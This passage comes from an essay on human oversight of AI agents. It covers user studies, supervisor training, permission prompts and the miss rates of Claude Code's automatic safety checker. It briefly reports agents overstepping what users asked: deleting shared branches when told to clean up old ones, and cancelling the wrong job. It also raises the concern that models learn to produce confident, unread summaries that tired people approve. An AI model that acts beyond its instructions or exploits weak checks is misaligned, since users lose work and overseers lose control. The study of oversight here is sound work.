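| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In all but six tasks, people checked more than the study required. Telling them to "always check the output" would have achieved little, because most of those who failed did check, but for the wrong thing. Their confidence didn't show whether they had removed the defect either, since they rated it at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

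### What carries over from other supervisors' training

None of these studies compared trained supervisors with untrained ones. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, because they showed participants their own results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% afterwards. No group went without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

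**Listing the tasks** carries over fairly well to AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. These are close to Sheridan's planning, teaching and monitoring. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, the same mistake that hid the billing defect.

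*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that organizations can use to record who does each oversight task. It covers what overseers monitor, how they judge risk and what they have the authority to change. When the researchers tried it on an AI hiring system, they found that some responsibilities could be left unassigned even though two people had the title of overseer. The template also separates real-time oversight from looking for patterns over weeks. Looking for patterns may suit agents better when they work too fast to watch.

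Operating limits don't carry over so easily. A deployer can replace some of them with limits on what the agent may do. For example, it would be very hard to prove that an agent orders medical supplies reliably, but the payment system can automatically enforce a clear limit, such as spending up to $200 at three approved suppliers, so the manager doesn't need training to remember it.

**Staging failures** is easier with an agent than with a robot, because a mistake in a copy of the software or a mock shop harms nobody. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures by how they violate the user's expectations, a useful starting point for training scenarios. Trainers could also use Anthropic's incident examples. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", probably meaning copies of code on their own machine, and the agent tried to delete shared ones too. In another, a user said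 "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name.

Trainers should build exercises around lasting kinds of error, such as the wrong item, the wrong recipient or a task the user never requested, because the quirks of one version may disappear while the course is still in use. They should also spread the staged failures out over time. In the Dissanayake experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a few staged failures every week would do more good than a single day of them.

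Competence testing also suits employees who work with AI agents, but the test should focus on the work itself. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only seven advanced programmers and six beginners took part, but the result makes sense, and someone who couldn't review a colleague's code shouldn't be the only person reviewing an agent's.

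Private customers are the hardest case. Many use an agent because they can't do the task themselves, and developers are unlikely to make them pass a test first. As with machines, if users can't reliably catch a dangerous action, the developer should therefore prevent it, make it reversible or have something else check it.

### What developers tell users

A permission request is also risk information. Like the browser warning that blocked fake websites, it appears at the moment of decision and requires an answer. Its weaknesses are unclear wording and repetition. "Permanently delete 412 files, including three you changed today?" is clearer than "Run cleanup.sh?", which means nothing to most people, but people would start to ignore even the clearer request if it appeared 50 times a day. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed,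 compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them may have just wanted a different plan, but they must at least have looked at the one proposed.

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's tests and known risks. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's tendency to do more than users intended. A system card is more like an engineer's hazard record than a ward notice. It describes a model, which may run in several products with different permissions, so users can't learn from it what to do when a particular request appears. Help pages are closer to a manual, and people usually read them to learn how to do something, not what might go wrong.

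Claude Code's automatic mode is a good product to compare with a medical device. A second model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user sees far fewer approval requests. The table compares the two Anthropic posts with the expectations for developers in the FDA's draft guidance and the EU's Article 13.

| Expected content | What the posts tell users | What is missing |
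|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Long coding tasks. Users should still review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves | A way to tell which changes are high-stakes |
| Performance | The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real unwanted actions | Confidence intervals. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be below 10% or close to 30% |
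| Performance for different groups | Results for several sets of test cases | Results by type of project or the user's experience |
| Known limitations | The checker often recognizes the danger but wrongly concludes that the user agreed to it | Very little |
| What happens when it can't proceed | After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user | How to review those requests |
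| What users should do | "Stay aware of residual risk" and use judgment about where to run it | A specific action |

The posts are franker than many product announcements. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and acknowledges that the mode may be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. The advice to users is the weakest part, and has the same fault as "take care around robots". The fallback is also awkward, because when the checker keeps blocking the agent, the decision returns to a person, and people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment.

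A software company has good reasons not to write risk information the way a device maker does. A ventilator has a narrow purpose, so its error rate is informative to its users, whereas an agent's error rate on one kind of project may reveal little about its error rate on another. Programmers can undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version, and a bad edit rarely injures anyone. The automatic checker also protects users, and is a better use of effort than a longer warning. But these reasons don't justify leaving out a confidence interval, which takes one line, or an example of a high-stakes change.

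AI agents can also change so quickly that a label that takes a year to validate would describe an outdated version of the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the mode began as a preview for some customers on March 24, 2026, and reached all Claude Code users on July 10. It became the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

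But these changes also altered the user's job, from answering requests to deciding which work shouldn't run automatically. Customers who hadn't chosen a setting got a notice inside the product. That is enough to announce a new default, but it gives them no practice at making the new decision. An employer could provide that practice in half an hour by having staff sort 20 of their own recent tasks into those the agent may do alone and those it may not.

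### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about lost skill in process plants to AI agents. They add that developers may worsen the problem by training new models on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident summaries they haven't read, the next model may learn to produce more such summaries.

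The paper relies on other people's evidence, some of it indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skill declines.

The argument also combines two possible causes of skill loss. Supervisors may lose skill because they no longer do the work, or because hours of checking wear them out. The first calls for regular practice without the agent, and the second for breaks and shorter shifts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these, along with having supervisors write down their own answers before seeing the agent's and planting known errors to see who catches them. They warn that employers could use such tests for surveillance. They don't test any of the remedies. A study that measured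 supervisors' unaided work over a year would help show which ones work.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for someone to judge, they reply, while an agent asks for permission to act as part of a plan already under way. They answer the claim that better tools will solve the problem by arguing that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The interface that made people more confident in errors they had missed supports this argument.

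Other researchers start from the design of the supervisor's job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many simply regraded everything, at less than 15 seconds an answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Supervisors can focus on those weaknesses only if someone has told them what they are, so this approach depends partly on training.

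*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports a longer trial of better interface design, in which eight university tutors spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The work was repetitive, but a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made it more stimulating. They also liked a feature for sharing examples with each other. They still doubted whether their corrections mattered, with some reason, since the university used the corrections to update the assistant only once. Screen design can't fix that, because the employer has to act on what supervisors report and tell them what changed.

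Human supervisors may be most useful for checking what AI agents can't. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents. Those rates are low, but the agents often found errors by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

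The ward manager's job could follow the same pattern. Within a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers, the agent would search and compare without asking permission, then stop once for the manager's approval before paying. The manager would have one short order to read, and would know better than any automatic checker whether the ward needs 5,000 medium gloves.
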